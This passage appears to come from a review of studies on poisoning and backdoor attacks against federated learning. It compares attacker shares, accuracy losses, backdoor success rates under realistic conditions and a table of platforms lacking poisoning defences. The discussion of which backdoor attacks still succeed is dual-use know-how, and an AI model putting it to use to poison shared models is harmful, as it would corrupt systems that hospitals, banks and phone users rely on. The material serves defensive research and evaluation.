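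Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two attackers realistic. The first can only feed false data to its clients and never sees the global model. It might control 0.1% of clients, since it doesn't need to break into the training software. The second falsifies updates and sees the global model whenever the server selects one of its devices, but it might control only 0.01% of clients. In a population of a billion phones, that would still be 100,000. At the researchers' estimate of $25 per phone, the hardware would cost $2.5 million, which a government could easily afford.

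The simulations of both attackers used 1,000 to 34,000 clients, and the server picked 25 to 50 of them in each round. The table gives the percentage accuracy under a plain average.

| Dataset | No attack | False data, 0.1% of clients | False updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

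Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. This is hard to reconcile with accuracy losses of nine or ten points, especially since they call a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a live service. They also give conflicting figures for FEMNIST. In the detailed results, false updates reduce accuracy by about two points and false data by about five.

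Plain averaging kept working in these tests mainly because most rounds contained no attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that a single false update of unlimited size could stop the model from learning, and that picking more clients per round made this attack stronger. At Gboard's scale, about half the rounds would include an attacker even if only 0.01% of clients were malicious, so the result doesn't carry over to a system of that size.

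The results for a simple limit on the size of each update are much more convincing. With this limit, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, every attack reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point at these shares of compromised clients. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients sending false updates, accuracy fell by less than five points with the size limit and did not fall with the other two rules. The size limit requires about as much server computation as a plain average, while the computation for Multi-Krum grows with the square of the number of clients. Limiting how much data each client could use also made false data almost harmless.

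For hospitals and banks, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that false records from patients or customers had no effect, even when the server simply averaged the updates. They didn't test false updates from the organisations themselves because they consider that threat impractical. They argue that an attacker would have to break into a professionally run system and stay there, or an organisation would have to breach its contract. This is plausible, but an employee with access to the training software wouldn't need to break in. A simulation can't check the argument because it is about people and institutions.

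All of these tests concern attacks on overall accuracy. They leave open whether a few clients could plant a backdoor.

### Backdoors under less ideal conditions

Chen and colleagues address backdoors with TFLlib, a software framework for testing attacks on federated learning. It simulates federated learning under conditions meant to resemble real use, so its results do not come from observing attacks on live systems.

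Chen and colleagues assume an attacker that knows what its compromised clients know, including the global model and the clients' own data. These clients can also share their past updates. Chen and colleagues consider access to honest clients' updates unrealistic, partly because an attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss the deadline for sending its own updates.

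The tests used 100 clients, with ten picked at random each round, and plain averaging without defences. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious. The tests covered two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST), two text datasets (IMDB film reviews and AGNews news articles) and two tabular datasets (shopping records and Texas hospital discharges). TFLlib also contains attacks on overall accuracy, but the paper reports results only for backdoors.

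Chen and colleagues compared an ideal setting with a practical one. In the ideal setting, clients had similar data (except on FEMNIST), equally fast devices and reliable connections. In the practical setting, clients had different mixtures of classes, slower devices trained for fewer passes, and some updates failed to arrive. Chen and colleagues averaged a backdoor's success rate over the last tenth of training, rather than measuring it only in the last round, and recorded how much it varied.

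Several attacks succeeded almost every time in the ideal setting. In the practical one, the results depended much more on the attack and the data:

- On the hospital records, an attack called EdgeCase, which targets unusual inputs, remained effective. Three others had much lower success rates.
- On the shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients did well at one share of malicious clients but not at others. At that share, the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, so an operator would probably have noticed.
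- On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still had high success rates.

Realistic conditions therefore made backdoors less reliable but did not remove the danger. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to random selection, small numbers of attackers and differences between clients. But they define the two settings as differing only in the clients' data, devices and connections, and they describe random selection as part of the common protocol. If both settings used random selection, it can't explain the gap.

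The Replace attack may also have performed poorly because it was tested without boosting, which it depends on. Chen and colleagues argue that a practical attacker shouldn't boost its updates because this damages the model's ordinary accuracy, but they don't publish the scaling factors they used, so it's unclear whether they boosted Replace.

Chen and colleagues also count much stronger attackers as practical than Shejwalkar and colleagues do. The lowest share of malicious clients that Chen and colleagues consider is 1%, a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow an attacker who falsifies updates. One percent of Gboard's billion installations would be ten million phones.

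### Protection in federated learning software

Chen and colleagues also compiled a table of 14 federated learning platforms. The version below keeps the entries that bear on poisoning.

| Platform | Developer | Intended use | Differential privacy | Secure aggregation | Listed protection against poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFF | Google | Simulation | Yes | No | None |
| FLUTE | Microsoft | Simulation | Yes | No | None |
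| FATE | WeBank | Deployment | No | Yes | None |
| IBM FL | IBM | Deployment | Yes | Yes | Krum |
| MindSpore Federated | Huawei | Deployment | Yes | Yes | None |
| PySyft | OpenMined | Deployment | Yes | No | None |
| FedLearner | ByteDance | Deployment | No | No | None |
| FederatedScope | Alibaba | Both | Yes | No | Bulyan, Krum and others |
| PaddleFL | Baidu | Both | Yes | Yes | None |
| FedScale | University of Michigan | Simulation | Yes | Yes | None |
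| FedML | University of Southern California | Both | Yes | Yes | None |
| FedLab | UESTC, China | Simulation | Yes | No | None |
| PFLlib | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Simulation | Yes | No | None |
| Flower | University of Cambridge | Simulation | Yes | Yes | Bulyan, Krum |

Eleven of the 14 platforms have no listed protection against poisoning. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that practitioners have ignored most of the academic defences, which they consider complex and resource-intensive to run. But six of the platforms are only for simulation, so their lack of protection exposes no live system. Six of the eight platforms that operators can deploy have no listed protection.

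An entry of "none" may also understate what a platform can do. Nine of the 11 offer differential privacy, which normally comes with a cap on the size of updates. That cap is the defence that worked well in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests, but the operator has to switch it on and choose a sensible limit. Chen and colleagues cite papers and code repositories from 2017 to 2023 for these platforms, so newer versions may have features that the table omits.

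### Why XFED's results look so much worse

Mouri and colleagues conclude from their XFED experiments that federated learning is much less secure than people believed. They explicitly reject Shejwalkar and colleagues' view that a plain average can protect a real system. The three studies make very different assumptions.

| | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Mouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
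| Share of malicious clients in the main results | 0.1% with false data, 0.01% with false updates | 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Clients per round | 25 to 50 out of thousands | 10 of 100 | All of them in most tests |
| Attacker's aim | Lower overall accuracy | Plant a backdoor | Lower overall accuracy |
| Server's defence | Plain average and three others | Plain average | Plain average and nine others |

XFED's attacker does far more damage than Shejwalkar and colleagues' attacker because it has 2,000 times the share of clients. Knowledge doesn't explain the disagreement, since XFED's attacker knows less. It doesn't know the aggregation rule, and its clients can't share their updates.

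Mouri and colleagues tested a larger population of 50,000 handwriting clients, from which the server picked 500 each round. But they again made 20% of the clients malicious by default, so each round included about 100 attackers. If 0.01% of clients were malicious, the whole population would contain five attackers, and about 95% of rounds would include none of them.

Mouri and colleagues argue that malware could reach a large share of clients because XFED's clients never have to communicate with one another. This would save the attacker the expense and risk of running a command server, but not the other costs that Shejwalkar and colleagues list. Mouri and colleagues illustrate the threat with a hypothetical attack on Gboard, in which malware intercepts training on each phone and alters the update. Phones don't produce updates for models trained on Google's newer system, so the malware would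 have none to alter.

XFED's assumptions are more realistic for a small federation. One dishonest member among five hospitals is 20% of the clients, and it needs no malware because it controls its own machines. Large phone networks are safe because only a low percentage of their clients are malicious, but a small federation has to depend on contracts and the server's defences.

### What public incidents could reveal

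The evidence on both sides of this dispute comes from simulations. Mouri and colleagues cite real malware such as Triada, Joker and Stuxnet to show that attackers can secretly take over many devices or target particular systems. These are precedents for the first stage of their attack, but not for poisoning a federated model.

A lack of publicly known incidents would be only weak evidence that live systems are safe. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85% without poisoning. A backdoor would be even harder to notice, and a company that found one might not publish it. The public record would be more informative if operators regularly tested their models for poisoning and reported the results, including tests that found nothing.
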